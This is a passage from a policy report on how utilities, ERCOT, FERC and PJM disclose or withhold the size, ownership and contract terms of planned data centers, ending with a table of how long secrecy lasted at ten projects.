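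Reviewers with access to the full contracts can also miss problems. In Utah, access seems to have helped. The two state agencies questioned the application and reached a settlement with the utility that set more detailed rules for keeping the new customer's costs out of other customers' rates. The rules also bar the utility from charging other customers for the new power sources without a separate commission decision. In Michigan, commission staff read the contracts without other parties, and Nessel argues that DTE's application left out cost categories and the modeling that utilities normally supply for large investments. Staff can ask for missing information, but an opposing party has more reason to look for it. Wisconsin's staff also had Alliant's full application, but did not notice how over-redacted the public version was.

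Alabama's procedure may not produce a decision that the public can read. Under the tariff that Alabama Power proposed in August, a contract would take effect after 45 days unless the commission rejected it, with no vote required. The attorney general's office has argued that a similar practice, in use since 1996, may have been illegal. A state law that took effect on October 1, 2026, requires the commission to determine whether the largest contracts cover their costs and benefit other customers. The commission had not settled how to do this when Alabama Power published its explanation.

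As in Wisconsin, the claim that redaction is meant to keep information from competitors is most convincing for prices. Alabama Power has also argued that a minimum bill or contract length means little without the price, because a customer who guarantees less but pays more may be a better deal for everyone else. This is correct, but it means the public cannot judge the promised protections at all while the price is secret.

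The argument is weaker for size. Alabama Power withheld the capacity in all three contracts, but a Birmingham television station had already reported the Nebius project as 300 MW. The utility's parent, Southern Company, told investors that Alabama Power had added about 3 GW of data center contracts in one quarter, bringing the total to 4 GW. Publishing that total gives competitors little help because it does not reveal any one customer's plans, but it gives investors a better idea of the scale than someone can get from reading the contracts.

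Alabama Power also defends a customer's right to hide its corporate affiliations. Commission records from December 2025, in a case about solar projects, already linked Dotier to Meta, and trade reporters had connected Alabama ADC Holdings with Nebius by February 2026. Only Woostor's owner was still unknown when the Energy and Policy Institute looked. If regulators know who owns Woostor, that may be enough to protect customers from a bad contract, but it does not help anyone else find out whose computers the power will run.

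## Texas: the grid operator asks 433 projects for permission to publish

Regulators in Michigan, Utah and Alabama reviewed data centers' power supply one contract at a time. In Texas, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the power grid for most of the state, collects information on large grid requests throughout its region. In August 2026, the governor ordered it to collect much more. ERCOT later asked the developers of 433 projects for permission to publish their answers. By December 3, the developers of only six had agreed.

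Texas keeps its grid largely outside federal electricity regulation, so state rules determine most of what the public can see. ERCOT may order power lines to other regions disconnected to avoid becoming a "public utility" under federal law. The Public Utility Commission of Texas oversees ERCOT, but the two follow different rules on public records, so what a person can obtain may depend on which one they ask.

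### What ERCOT protects, and for how long

ERCOT's protocols, the rulebook for the Texas electricity market, define "Protected Information" that ERCOT and the companies in the market may not pass on except as the protocols allow. In the August 2026 edition (ERCOT, 2026), several kinds of protected information apply to data centers. One is metered electricity use traceable to a specific customer. Another is "Proprietary Customer Information", which a market company compiles in the normal course of business and which would let someone identify the customer. This includes names, addresses, past and expected electricity use, contract terms and prices. A more general clause covers any information that a company marks as protected in writing when handing it over, unless the protocols expressly exclude it. ERCOT also has its own category for critical infrastructure information, similar to the federal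 one.

For power plants, protection usually ends quickly. When a plant breaks down, its name, its fuel, the lost megawatts and the cause lose protection after three days. Most details of a plant's bids lose it within 60 days, and trades between companies after 180. The clauses on customers' meter data and Proprietary Customer Information give no end dates, so ERCOT might never disclose which data centers had been using a failed plant's power.

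The customer clause has two exceptions. Customers can authorize publication in a manner the commission has approved, which is why ERCOT needed the developers' permission. The clause also does not apply if redaction or grouping makes it impossible to identify the customer, so ERCOT can publish totals.

The best-known total, the size of the queue, grew from more than 410 GW in March 2026 to 438 GW in June and about 474 GW in August. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) reports that the August figure is more than five times the grid's record peak demand and attributes about 90% of the requests to data centers.

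The queue total poorly predicts how much developers will build, partly because it includes duplicate applications. A lawyer at Bracewell (2026) told the Houston Business Journal in August that developers had submitted only about 205 GW for ERCOT's next connection study. ERCOT also publishes totals for smaller groups of projects. That month it reported that 17 data centers and cryptocurrency mines, with a combined peak demand of 6,608 MW, had finished every step except getting ERCOT's final approval to switch on. They average almost 390 MW each, so some must be very large, but the total does not show where they are.

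### Asking ERCOT or asking the commission

People can request records from ERCOT under the Public Utility Commission of Texas' rule 25.362, *Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) Governance*. ERCOT should normally provide public information within ten business days. It may withhold information that it collects under its own rules only if those rules designate that information as Protected Information.

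The rule also lets the commission's staff challenge the designation by seeking to release protected information. The commissioners then decide in a contested case, in which the staff, ERCOT and the company that supplied the information can all take part. Anyone who claims confidentiality must give specific reasons and legal authority in writing.

This puts a burden on a company that wants secrecy, but the rule leaves it to the staff to act. A journalist or resident would have to persuade them to do so or ask the commission to review ERCOT's decision. Private parties must generally go through ERCOT's own dispute procedures before requesting a review, while the staff can skip them.

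The Texas Public Information Act offers another way to request these records. The Texas Attorney General has ruled that the act does not cover requests made directly to ERCOT, but does cover ERCOT's records when the commission holds them. If the commission wants to withhold a record, the attorney general's office rules on whether it may, and the commission can challenge that ruling in court.

The commission has gone to court at least twice over large computing sites. A 2023 law required cryptocurrency mines with a load above 75 MW to register with the commission by February 2025. The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that the commission refused requests, including some from the Tribune's own journalists, to release the mines' names, locations, owners and power consumption. An outside verifier would want almost exactly the same information about a data center. The attorney general's office largely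 sided with the journalists in May 2025, and the commission sued.

The later lawsuit concerns data centers as well as mines. In 2025 the legislature told the commission to survey both about their water and energy use. *PUC sues Paxton’s office over release of data center records* (Martinez and Goldenstein, 2026) reports that the commission sued the attorney general's office on October 5, 2026, to block the release of two items from the survey, each facility's county and its regional water planning area.

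The commission relies on the Texas Homeland Security Act. It argues that these details could help terrorists and that they become sensitive when combined with other survey answers, such as power demand, water sources, cooling technology and the infrastructure that serves the facility. It does not ask the court to make the whole survey confidential.

The point about combining facts is reasonable in principle, because a list of sites with their water sources and power supply would help an attacker more than any one of those facts. But a Texas county is a large area, and a building that uses hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide in one. Reporters have also found many of the sites without the survey. In *A data center boom is coming to Texas. See where they're going*, Foxhall, Mahajan and Ford (2026) identified at least 248 planned projects in the state.

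If the commission wins, the public could still see much of the survey, but without locations. An outsider might match some entries to known projects by size or cooling system, but finding an unknown project that way would be much harder.

### What SB 6 makes customers disclose

A 2025 Texas law, SB 6, addresses duplicate requests and applies to customers of at least 75 MW. According to the Compute Law Blog, a customer must tell its utility whether it is pursuing a substantially similar request elsewhere in Texas, if approval of that request would lead it to materially change, delay or withdraw this one. The customer may withhold or anonymize competitively sensitive details, and the utility may share the information only with the commission and ERCOT.

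A developer that wants one 300 MW campus might apply for power at two Texas sites. It would have to tell each utility about the other application, but could probably leave out the other site's location. Each utility would then know that the 300 MW of demand might never materialize at its site, which is most of what it needs for planning. ERCOT, however, has to find both applications to avoid counting the project twice. It might match them by size and date, but that would be difficult if the developer had used a different shell company for each site and said little about the other request.

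The law could therefore make ERCOT's total more accurate without making any single project easier for the public to identify. It also covers only requests in Texas, so a developer choosing between a site there and one in Louisiana would not have to mention the Louisiana request.

Customers must also disclose backup generators that cannot send power to the grid but can serve at least half of the site's demand. This information would help a verifier who could see it, because a site with large generators can run more computers than its grid connection alone could power.

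In March 2026 the commission proposed section 25.194 of its electricity rules to put the law's connection standards into effect. By that summer ERCOT was already asking for similar information. Its planning guide requires developers who want a place in the next connection study to report any substantially similar requests, their backup generation and power purchases, and their progress on permits and site work.

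### The governor's audit

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told the commission and ERCOT to audit every data center advancing through the connection process, and to let none move forward until the audit was done. One reason he gave in his letter (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) was that some data centers had not complied with the commission's survey of water and power use. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in June that only 28 companies had answered the survey, a level of participation one legislator called "pretty pathetic", and that their answers covered 92 facilities at various stages of development.

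Abbott's order had a much stronger penalty behind it, because any project that did not meet the requirements would be denied a connection to the grid. The order asked each project for:

- its ownership and controlling interests
- its expected annual and peak power consumption, and any plans for generating its own power
- its expected water consumption, water sources and cooling technology
- all state and local tax breaks and other public aid, received or expected
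- its measures to limit noise, light, traffic and other effects on neighbors

ERCOT divided the work into two parts, described in its August 20 presentation to the commission (ERCOT, 2026). One is a survey of effects on communities, which covers most of Abbott's questions. It goes to data centers and cryptocurrency mines of at least 25 MW that have not yet switched on. Those of 75 MW or more receive it only if ERCOT has provisionally accepted them for its next connection study. Weber (2026) reports in *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* that ERCOT released the survey questions on September 18.

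The other part checks whether large projects qualify for that study, called Batch Zero. The study is a one-time assessment of how new loads of at least 75 MW would affect the grid's reliability. The requirements depend on how a project qualified. Some developers must confirm who the end user is, and ERCOT can ask for proof.

| Subject | What the developer submits first | Further evidence ERCOT may request |
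|---|---|---|
| Control of the site | A deed, lease, purchase agreement or option | The site design |
| End user | A legal declaration | An electric service agreement, or a binding contract with the end user |
| Affiliated companies | A signed form, where it applies | An organizational chart, formation papers and ownership papers |
| Equipment with long delivery times | A legal declaration | Purchase orders and delivery schedules |
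| Similar requests, permits, backup generation and power purchases | A disclosure | None listed |

For a project that had to supply all of this, ERCOT's file would contain the site, the megawatts, the dates, the companies behind the applicant and probably the end user's name. That could be enough to answer nearly every question that reporters in Ohio and Louisiana spent months investigating. Mason McCallister's search in Bells, Texas, turned up only the developer's name.

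A data center's owner may not be its end user, as with Meta's Hyperion project in Louisiana. The check on end users is therefore more useful to a verifier than the governor's question about ownership, though a verifier may never see the results.

### What silence costs a developer

A large project that fails the eligibility check, or does not answer it, loses its place in Batch Zero. This is a serious penalty because the rules for later connections are still uncertain. ERCOT's presentation lists no specific penalty for ignoring the community survey. It says only that a confidential version of the survey report will identify the projects that did not respond, so the public may not learn which ones they were. The governor's threat to deny connections is broad enough to cover the survey too, but it is unclear whether ERCOT would block a project just for leaving questions about noise unanswered.

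Abbott's order delayed fewer pending connections than it first appeared to. ERCOT immediately stopped giving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more approval to switch on, which affected the 17 projects that had finished everything else. But factories and other large customers could still get approval, and so could data centers and mines of 25 to 75 MW, because Batch Zero does not cover them. ERCOT's April list had 157 data centers and mines in that range, with a total demand of about 8,766 MW, and their developers still received the survey.

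ERCOT also asked the commission for permission to classify projects provisionally by August 31 and to keep some of them in its grid stability studies during the audit. Without that permission, the unfinished audit alone would have caused projects to miss their planned start dates in early 2027. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the commission's August 20 action confirmed that projects could keep advancing under modified procedures. ERCOT did not ask to move the April 9, 2027 deadline for the Batch Zero results but warned that it might have to later.

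ERCOT plans to file separate reports on the eligibility check and the community survey on December 10, 2026, a week before the commission's next open meeting.

### Six projects out of 433

Developers had to answer the state's questions but could refuse to let their answers be published. ERCOT wants to publish data centers' water use, electricity demand and noise levels (Foxhall, 2026, *ERCOT wants data centers to publicly disclose project details*). It originally planned to publish their exact coordinates too.

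Some developers objected to the coordinates, citing "security concerns". On December 3, ERCOT announced that it would publish only the county of each project whose developer agreed. Officials said the same day that the developers of six of the 433 projects, or about 1.4%, had agreed, and this was still the latest figure on December 6. *Texas makes it harder to track where new data centers are being built* (Skinner, 2026) reports that ERCOT also moved the deadline for permission from December 4 to December 15. ERCOT will then announce how many developers agreed, and will probably publish their information in January 2027.

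The count does not show that almost every developer wants secrecy, because ERCOT may publish only with permission and so treats a developer that has not replied the same as one that has refused. Many companies leave optional paperwork until the last day. They can also be slow with paperwork that matters to them. When ERCOT reviewed 290 of the technical models that developers must submit for Batch Zero, only about 18% were acceptable the first time. Some developers may also need to ask a landowner or future tenant before they can publish anything, since nondisclosure agreements are so common in these projects.

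The low number is still informative because ERCOT announced it only a day before the original deadline, when developers had little time left to agree. They also had little to gain from agreeing. A developer that published its electricity demand would help its rivals and perhaps its local opponents, and it would apparently lose nothing by staying silent. Even developers that do not much mind disclosure might prefer to let others go first.

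Developers' cooperation with the audit is weak evidence of how they feel about publicity. The data center company QTS agreed in August to take part, according to the law firm Seyfarth. Michael Jewell, a lawyer who has represented large industrial companies on energy policy, told The Texas Tribune that data centers were "absolutely willing to comply". But a company that needs a grid connection has a strong reason to answer the state's questions, and Jewell was not talking about publishing the answers.

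The security explanation is easier to test. ERCOT will now publish only the county, so developers whose only objection was to exact coordinates should be willing to agree. A large increase in consents by December 15 would fit that explanation, but it could also come from developers who were waiting for the deadline. Projects whose sites are already public would be more informative. Their developers have little reason to hide the county, so any who still refuse are probably more concerned about their electricity demand, their water use or the public's reaction.

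Even if every developer agreed, the publication would cover less than half of the 474 GW that developers had requested. The survey includes only data centers and mines of 25 to 75 MW, plus the larger ones that ERCOT has provisionally accepted for Batch Zero. Batch Zero holds at most about 205 GW, and the smaller projects add about 9 GW. Many of the missing requests may be duplicates or unlikely to be built, but a verifier looking for early signs of a large cluster would want to see those too. The developers who agree may also differ from the rest, for instance because they had already announced their projects.

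A county and a demand figure would be most useful where few data centers are planned. They would confirm the size of the one known site in a rural county, but they might not show which project an entry described in a county with ten proposals.

ERCOT's plan is also hard to reconcile with the commission's lawsuit. ERCOT chose to publish counties as a safer alternative to coordinates, but the commission that oversees it is telling a judge that a facility's county, combined with its power demand, could help terrorists. A developer's permission resolves the customer confidentiality problem, but it would not make the information less useful to an attacker. If ERCOT publishes the counties and electricity demand of even a few projects in January, the commission will find it harder to explain why it must withhold the same kind of information about others.

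## The federal rule on critical infrastructure information, and what grid planning files still show

The Texas commission bases its security argument on a state law. The federal rule on Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII) mostly covers engineering details, so it is a weak basis for hiding that a data center is planned, or whose it is. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission, releases CEII only to people who have a good reason to see it, and nearly all of them must first sign a nondisclosure agreement.

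### What counts as CEII

Congress added section 215A to the Federal Power Act in 2015, and FERC wrote its current procedures a year later. FERC's *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII)*, as it stood in the 2020 edition of the federal regulations, combines two definitions. The first, for critical *energy* infrastructure information, covers specific engineering, vulnerability or detailed design information about existing or proposed infrastructure that:

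- gives details about the production, generation, transportation, transmission or distribution of energy
- could be useful to someone planning an attack
- is already exempt from mandatory disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)
- does more than "simply give the general location" of the infrastructure

The second definition, for critical *electric* infrastructure information, is broader. It covers unclassified information "related to" important parts of the high-voltage grid, existing or proposed. A federal agency must have produced or received the information, and FERC or the Secretary of Energy must have designated it. The definition does not repeat the exclusion for general locations, so a utility could try to use it to keep a map confidential. But the utility would have to justify the claim, which would be difficult for a substation visible from the road.

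A wiring diagram of the substation that will supply a data center fits the first definition well. The data center's town does not, and neither does the name of the company that will use the data center, because a name is not engineering or design information. Megawatt figures are less clear. A site's total would help an attacker very little, but the rule does protect a study showing which line overloads when another fails. Minnesota Power divided its Hermantown filing in roughly this way, applying the federal rules only to its three grid diagrams.

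Trade-secret rules protect a company's competitive position, and customer-information rules protect the customer's privacy. The CEII rule protects everyone who depends on the grid, so a customer's consent would not by itself end a designation. For example, developers in Texas can let ERCOT publish their electricity demand, but they could not release a designated model of the grid around their sites. A CEII file can also contain proprietary information, which the rule does not require FERC to release, so FERC might remove a customer's name on those grounds before giving the file to a requester.

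A company that wants FERC to protect part of a document as critical energy/electric infrastructure information (CEII) must explain why the material qualifies, propose how long the protection should last, mark the pages "DO NOT RELEASE" and file a redacted public version where practicable. FERC then keeps the marked parts nonpublic without deciding whether the claim is correct. FERC's CEII Coordinator must evaluate the material before designating it as CEII, but a page can stay secret on the company's marking alone until someone challenges it.

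A designation lasts up to five years, and FERC can renew it. The end of that period gives someone a reason to ask for a review, but FERC keeps treating the information as nonpublic until the Coordinator removes the designation. The submitter has at least five business days to comment before the removal, and can appeal.

A designation also exempts the information from FOIA and bars state, local and tribal authorities from releasing it under their own public records laws. The letter that revealed Hermantown's data center came from the city's files. If those files had also held a designated grid diagram, the city could not have released it. The Energy Department has a similar regulation for information its Secretary designates, so a researcher might have to apply there for material the department holds.

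### Asking FERC for a model with a new 300 MW load

Suppose a university researcher suspects that a company is planning a 300 MW data center and wants to know whether the local grid could supply it by 2028. The most useful file would be a power-flow model, which simulates the high-voltage network. It represents substations as numbered points called buses, joined by lines of known capacity, and calculates how much power each line would carry. The data center would appear as 300 MW of demand at one bus, or as part of that bus's larger total.

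The calculation does not need the customer's name, so the model almost certainly would not include it. Buses often have short labels, usually based on the substation's name, and a code name could end up in one by accident. The researcher can expect to learn where the planners put the load and when they expect it, but not whose it is. FERC can also release only the models it has, which grid operators and utilities send once a year, so a recent request might not be in the latest one.

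The researcher sends the Coordinator a signed request with their name, any former names, title, address and phone number, and identifies anyone they are acting for. They must attest that the request is accurate. The Coordinator can also ask for the researcher's date and place of birth.

The hardest part is the statement of need. The researcher must explain what work depends on the model, why they cannot do it without the model, whether other information would serve the same purpose and how long they need the file. They must also say whether the request is urgent and whether it relates to a particular FERC case. A researcher testing whether the grid can deliver 300 MW has a good case because the test requires a model. The case is weaker for someone who only wants to find data centers, since public planning documents might be enough.

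It would be a mistake to give the first reason while intending the second. FERC's *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information General Non-Disclosure Agreement* lets recipients use the information only for the purpose they gave. A verifier who wants to look for undeclared computing sites would have to say so, and FERC would then have to decide whether that is a legitimate need. FERC offers five agreements:

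| Agreement | Who signs it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| General | Researchers and other private requesters | May use the material to advise others but not disclose it; must report a breach within two business days |
| Media | Journalists | FERC strongly encourages them to consult its lawyers before publishing |
| Consultant | Paid advisers | May not show the material to a client whom FERC has not approved |
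| State agency | State employees | The material is on loan; they must tell FERC of any public records request for it and return it before leaving their jobs |
| Federal agency | Federal employees | Must protect the material as FERC does and refer FOIA requests to FERC |

FERC then notifies whoever submitted the model, who has at least five business days to comment. The Coordinator decides whether the file is CEII, weighs the researcher's need for it against the file's sensitivity, and may attach conditions to its release. If the Coordinator decides to release the file, the submitter gets at least five more business days' notice before the release, along with an answer to its objections.

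The Coordinator tries to meet the normal FOIA deadline of 20 working days. If the Coordinator refuses the request, the researcher has 20 business days to appeal to FERC's general counsel, who has another 20 to decide. After that, the researcher can go to a federal district court. Without extensions, a refusal and an unsuccessful appeal would take about 12 weeks, which is short compared with the two or three years it takes to plan and build a data center. A verified requester does not have to repeat the identity check or sign another agreement for the rest of the calendar year. An organization can also apply on behalf of all its staff if those with access sign the agreement.

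The restrictions on publishing are a bigger obstacle. The researcher can discuss the model only with people FERC has approved to see the same material, and cannot publish notes or other derived information that disclose it. Violations can bring civil penalties or criminal fines of up to $25,000 a day. The researcher could probably publish a general conclusion, such as that the region needs new lines before it can supply several large data centers. A map of the overloaded lines would clearly break the agreement. A statement that planners expect 300 MW in a certain county is harder to judge, and a careful researcher would ask FERC first. Even after a designation lapses, the researcher must protect the information until FERC or a court decides it no longer qualifies.

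### Who has an easier or harder route

Federal employees can request the information for official work directly from FERC staff without a statement of need, and a manager at the level of division director can approve the request. Participants in a FERC case can request a document from the company that filed it. The company must provide it within five business days of receiving a signed protective agreement, unless someone objects. Landowners near a project can get detailed route maps without signing anything. FERC approves interstate gas pipelines but not data centers, so this exception would mainly help landowners near a pipeline built to fuel a data center's power plant.

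Federal employees have a direct route to this information. State employees have to file a request under the general procedure, unless FERC chooses to share the information with their agency. A state regulator could therefore obtain a model to check a utility's description of a new load, but could not put the model in a public file.

The rule does not mention foreign requesters. A foreign researcher could use the general procedure, but the Coordinator can consider whether a requester poses a security risk, and might worry that FERC could not enforce the agreement abroad. FERC may also share CEII voluntarily with US authorities, grid companies and "other entities determined appropriate by the Commission". This wording is broad enough to cover a foreign or international body, but gives such a body no right to the information.

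### What PJM publishes about new loads

Many public documents contain more information about a planned data center than a power-flow model would. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, is a good example because its region includes northern Virginia, the largest data center cluster in the US. PJM (2026) states that it has no queue for new loads, so it has no central list like ERCOT's.

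Utilities ask PJM each year to adjust its demand forecast for the large customers they expect. According to *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2025), PJM asks for information in July, the utilities present their requests to a committee in September, and PJM publishes the final forecast in January. In September 2026, 12 utilities presented requests, mainly for data centers.

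These forecasts can reveal growth well before anyone announces a project. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) cites a November 2025 submission in which AES Ohio expected more than 6.3 GW of new load by 2032, enough to nearly triple its peak demand. That same month, Piqua's commissioners sped up approval of Project Klondike, a site AES Ohio later agreed to supply. Anyone who read the submission would have known that very large customers were coming to the utility's territory, but not that one had chosen Piqua.

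Plans for new lines and substations provide more local detail. If a utility must expand its own network for a new customer, it proposes a Supplemental Project. PJM's rules let outsiders review and comment on these projects. The Transmission Expansion Advisory Committee handles projects of 230 kilovolts or more, and a subregional committee handles lower-voltage ones. A new 138-kilovolt substation, like the existing one on Piqua's slides, would go to the subregional committee.

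Before PJM adds the project to its main planning model, it checks only that the project would not harm the wider grid. The public review also happens before that step, so someone who reads the committee papers might learn of a new substation earlier than a researcher who waits for FERC to release a model.

PJM also publishes a list of transmission projects. According to FERC, it includes the following fields:

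| Field | What it can suggest about a data center |
|---|---|
| Type of equipment | A new substation may mean one large customer; stronger wires on an existing line could have many causes |
| Primary driver | "Load growth" rules out routine replacement of old equipment but also covers ordinary customers |
| Status | Roughly how soon the site could get power |
| Cost | How much construction is needed, but not how many megawatts |
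| Cost allocation | Which utility's territory the project is in, because local customers pay for Supplemental Projects |

The list does not appear to show which projects are for data centers. A new substation with "load growth" as its driver is worth investigating, but it could serve a factory or several new housing developments.

State approval papers can fill in some of what is missing. The Virginia commission's order for Stafford County, which is in PJM's region, gives the location, so a researcher knows which land records and zoning agendas to search. It also lists the equipment and voltage, which give a rough idea of the scale. The stated reason, serving "a data center customer", answers the question that residents of Hermantown asked for months. Even labels such as Chesterfield County's "Customers A and B" have some use, because they show how many customers are behind a project and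 help a reader avoid counting one twice.

These documents are less useful for a site that needs no new lines, such as the one in Utah's docket 26-035-05. A similar site in PJM's region might never appear as a transmission project.

### What FERC asked for in June 2026

On June 18, 2026, FERC issued orders to six regional grid operators about how they handle large loads. In the order to PJM, FERC preliminarily found that PJM's transmission tariff appears to be unjust and unreasonable because it lacks clear rules for these customers. FERC told PJM and its utilities to defend the tariff or explain how they would fix it, so FERC's detailed suggestions are not yet requirements.

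FERC suggests defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site, with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts and a connection above 69 kilovolts. The definition excludes data centers that share a connection with a power plant. FERC is handling those data centers in a separate case.

FERC suggests that applications require nonrefundable fees and financial commitments that increase as a project advances, to discourage developers from filing requests for sites they may never use. It also wants applicants to tell PJM about any "substantially similar" pending request for the same customer, an idea it notes ERCOT had already proposed. As in Texas, a developer that used a different shell company for each site could make such requests hard to match. The applicant for transmission service is usually the local utility acting for the data center, so the data center company's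 name might not be on the application's front page.

FERC suggests completing the studies within 60 to 90 days and paying more attention to how large loads behave. Once a site is running, its utility might have to send PJM hourly forecasts and live measurements of the site's demand, and let PJM disconnect the site remotely in an emergency. The measurements could give PJM a detailed record of when each data center uses power, but the order does not ask PJM to publish it. PJM (2026) told FERC in July that large loads without enough new power supply of their own may have to cut their use before other customers do. To enforce this, PJM would need to know which sites those are.

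The section on cost transparency comes closest to a public queue. FERC wants PJM to post searchable data in one place on its website, covering:

- the total amount of proposed large loads in the region and in each transmission zone
- the planned grid upgrades for each request, by type of equipment
- the estimated costs of those upgrades

The postings would not have to include the site, megawatts, customer or end user of any individual request. They would also cover only upgrades from utilities' local planning, so a request that needed no upgrades would appear only in the totals. FERC acknowledges possible confidentiality concerns and asks PJM to look for ways to address them.

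The postings could still reveal more than FERC intends. If a zone has only one request, the zone's total is the size of that project. If a total rises by 300 MW between updates and a new substation appears on the list, a reader could reasonably infer that both changes come from the same project. PJM might respond by grouping small zones or rounding the totals.

In comments to FERC, Ohio's consumer advocate argued that the public has a right to know which entities are asking for large connections, and senior Democrats on the House energy committee wanted FERC to be able to tell which facilities were causing grid upgrades. FERC cited both but did not propose publishing names, because its aim is to show which costs come from large loads. State regulators need that information to stop households from paying for a data center's lines, and they can divide the costs fairly without publicly naming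 the customer.

FERC also has limited authority over retail customers. According to the law firm White & Case, FERC relies on the argument that the cost of upgrades for large loads affects the transmission rates it regulates. That argument is a strong basis for requiring cost data, but it would be harder to use to justify a public register of data centers and their tenants.

### How the grid operators replied

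FERC gave the operators 60 days to respond and said it would consider pausing the cases for up to 90 more. Most replies came in mid-November, when the combined period ended. *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) counted five replies by November 19. Ten days later, *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, reported that all six operators had filed between November 13 and 19. Both counts could be right if the sixth operator filed after Patel's article appeared.

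PJM's proposal could create something like a queue for loads. PJM (2026) plans to study data centers and new power plants together and cut the projected time from two years to one, which is still much longer than the 60 to 90 days FERC suggested for studying loads. In *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, John Miller (2026) of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, whose members want power quickly, argues that this "mega queue" would slow down both power plants and customers.

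A combined queue might not be public. FERC's standard procedures for power plants do require a public list of requests with each project's county, megawatts and expected start date, though the applicant can usually stay anonymous until it signs a connection agreement. FERC's June order does not call for a similar list for data centers, which even without names would be much more useful to an outside verifier than regional totals.

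Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026) reports that the other operators focused on cost transparency, flexible demand, and customers that bring their own power supply. ISO New England proposed a new application process for loads of at least 50 MW, starting in June 2027. Applicants would pay a $50,000 fee and a $150,000 study deposit, according to Headwaters Wire's *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers* (2026). These amounts are tiny compared with the cost of a large data center, so they would probably not stop a well-funded company from applying for several sites.

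MISO, the grid operator for Minnesota, Wisconsin, most of Michigan and much of Louisiana, had made two related proposals earlier in the fall. One would offer a 120-day study for loads above 200 MW and new power plants in the same zone (Howland, 2026, *MISO proposes fast-track large load, generation study process*). A faster study would help developers, but it would also give outsiders less time to notice a project between the request and construction.

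The other proposal would create a category of "computational loads", defined as sites above 50 MW where information technology equipment accounts for at least 25 MW of the demand (Howland, 2026, *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal*). MISO wants the category so that it can set reliability rules specifically for data centers. To apply it, MISO would need to know what is in the building, so it would probably have recorded the "communication services facility" in Hermantown as a computing site. The label would not separate AI training from web search or video, and the public would see it only if MISO published it.

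## How long secrecy lasted, and what ended it

A data center's purpose, its end user and its electricity demand rarely become public on the same day. Anyone looking for early signs of a large computing cluster needs all three, so it helps to measure four delays separately:

- until the public knew that the project was a data center
- until someone publicly named the end user
- until the megawatts were public
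- until the terms of the power contract were public

All four timelines start at the first documented contact or filing, which might be an email, an NDA, the registration of a shell company or a request to a utility. The numbers in parentheses are months since that date. "Withheld" means the information was still hidden in the latest known documents, and a dash means there is no firm date.

| Project | Start | Known to be a data center | End user named | Megawatts public | Contract terms public |
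|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosemount, Minnesota | June 2021 | Sept. 2023 (27) | Sept. 2023 (27) | — | — |
| Hermantown, Minnesota | Sept. 2024 | Sept. 2025 (12) | March 2026 (18) | Withheld | March 2026 (18), in part |
| Piqua, Ohio | Nov. 2025 | Nov. 2025 (0) | April 2026 (5) | — | — |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | March 2024 | Dec. 2024 (9) | Dec. 2024 (9) | Oct. 2024 (7), roughly | — |
| Boyce, Louisiana | Dec. 2024 | May 2026 (17) | — | May 2026 (17) | — |
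| Beaver Dam, Wisconsin | Dec. 2023 | Feb. 2025 (14) | April 2025 (16) | Feb. 2026 (26) | Feb. 2026 (26), in part |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Oct. 2025 | Oct. 2025 (0) | Oct. 2025 (0) | Oct. 2025 (0) | Withheld |
| Utah, docket 26-035-05 | By May 2025 | Feb. 2026 (9 or more) | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| Tucson, Arizona | March 2023 | June 2025 (27) | July 2025 (28) | July 2025 (28) | Aug. 2025 (29), at least in part |
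| Mason County, Kentucky | March 2025 | July 2025 (4) | Withheld | July 2025 (4) | — |

The zeros for Piqua and Saline Township are too low, because in both cases the earliest contact with a firm date was also the public disclosure. Piqua had signed its NDA before the November meeting, and DTE must have negotiated with its customer before filing the contracts. The name used for Saline Township is Oracle, the parent of the utility's customer, rather than OpenAI. Texas has no row because the search in Bells began with survey markers rather than a dated document.

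Some of the dates also depend on whether a news report or official confirmation counts as naming the company. For Piqua and Beaver Dam, the table gives the date of the first news report that named Meta, although official confirmation came months later.

A project's purpose usually came out first or on the same day as the company's name, and the contract terms came last. But in Mason County and at Hyperion, the public could learn the approximate size of the load before the company's name. In both cases a utility needed new equipment to serve the customer and had to describe the need in its records. In Beaver Dam, by contrast, residents knew for a year that they were getting a data center before they learned it could use 220 MW.

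### Project Blue in Tucson

Pima County signed an NDA with Amazon Web Services on March 1, 2023, for Amazon's project outside Tucson. Novaknown's *Amazon Drops Government NDAs After Keeping County Data-Center Talks Secret* (2026) reports that the county could not disclose the discussions without Amazon's written consent, unless public records law required it. According to Arizona Luminaria (2025), the local news site that obtained the agreement, the county promised to keep the company's name secret for five years or until the project was complete, whichever came first.

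The public heard nothing for more than two years. Then, on June 17, 2025, the county supervisors voted 3–2 to rezone 290 acres and sell the land to the developer, Beale Infrastructure. The sale depended on the city annexing the site, according to the City of Tucson's *Project Blue*.

Arizona Luminaria named Amazon on July 21, five weeks after the vote, based on a 2023 county memo. Kainz describes this as a leak, but the Arizona Daily Star reports that county officials called the memo's release a mistake, and Supervisor Matt Heinz said it was "not purposeful". If they are right, nobody decided to break the NDA, and no outsider could have counted on such an error to reveal the name.

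The news site later obtained the NDA through a records request. It published the story on October 1, 2025, 29 months before the NDA's five-year term was due to end. The NDA had always allowed disclosures required by the records law, so a request might have succeeded much earlier, but hardly anyone outside the county government knew there was anything to request.

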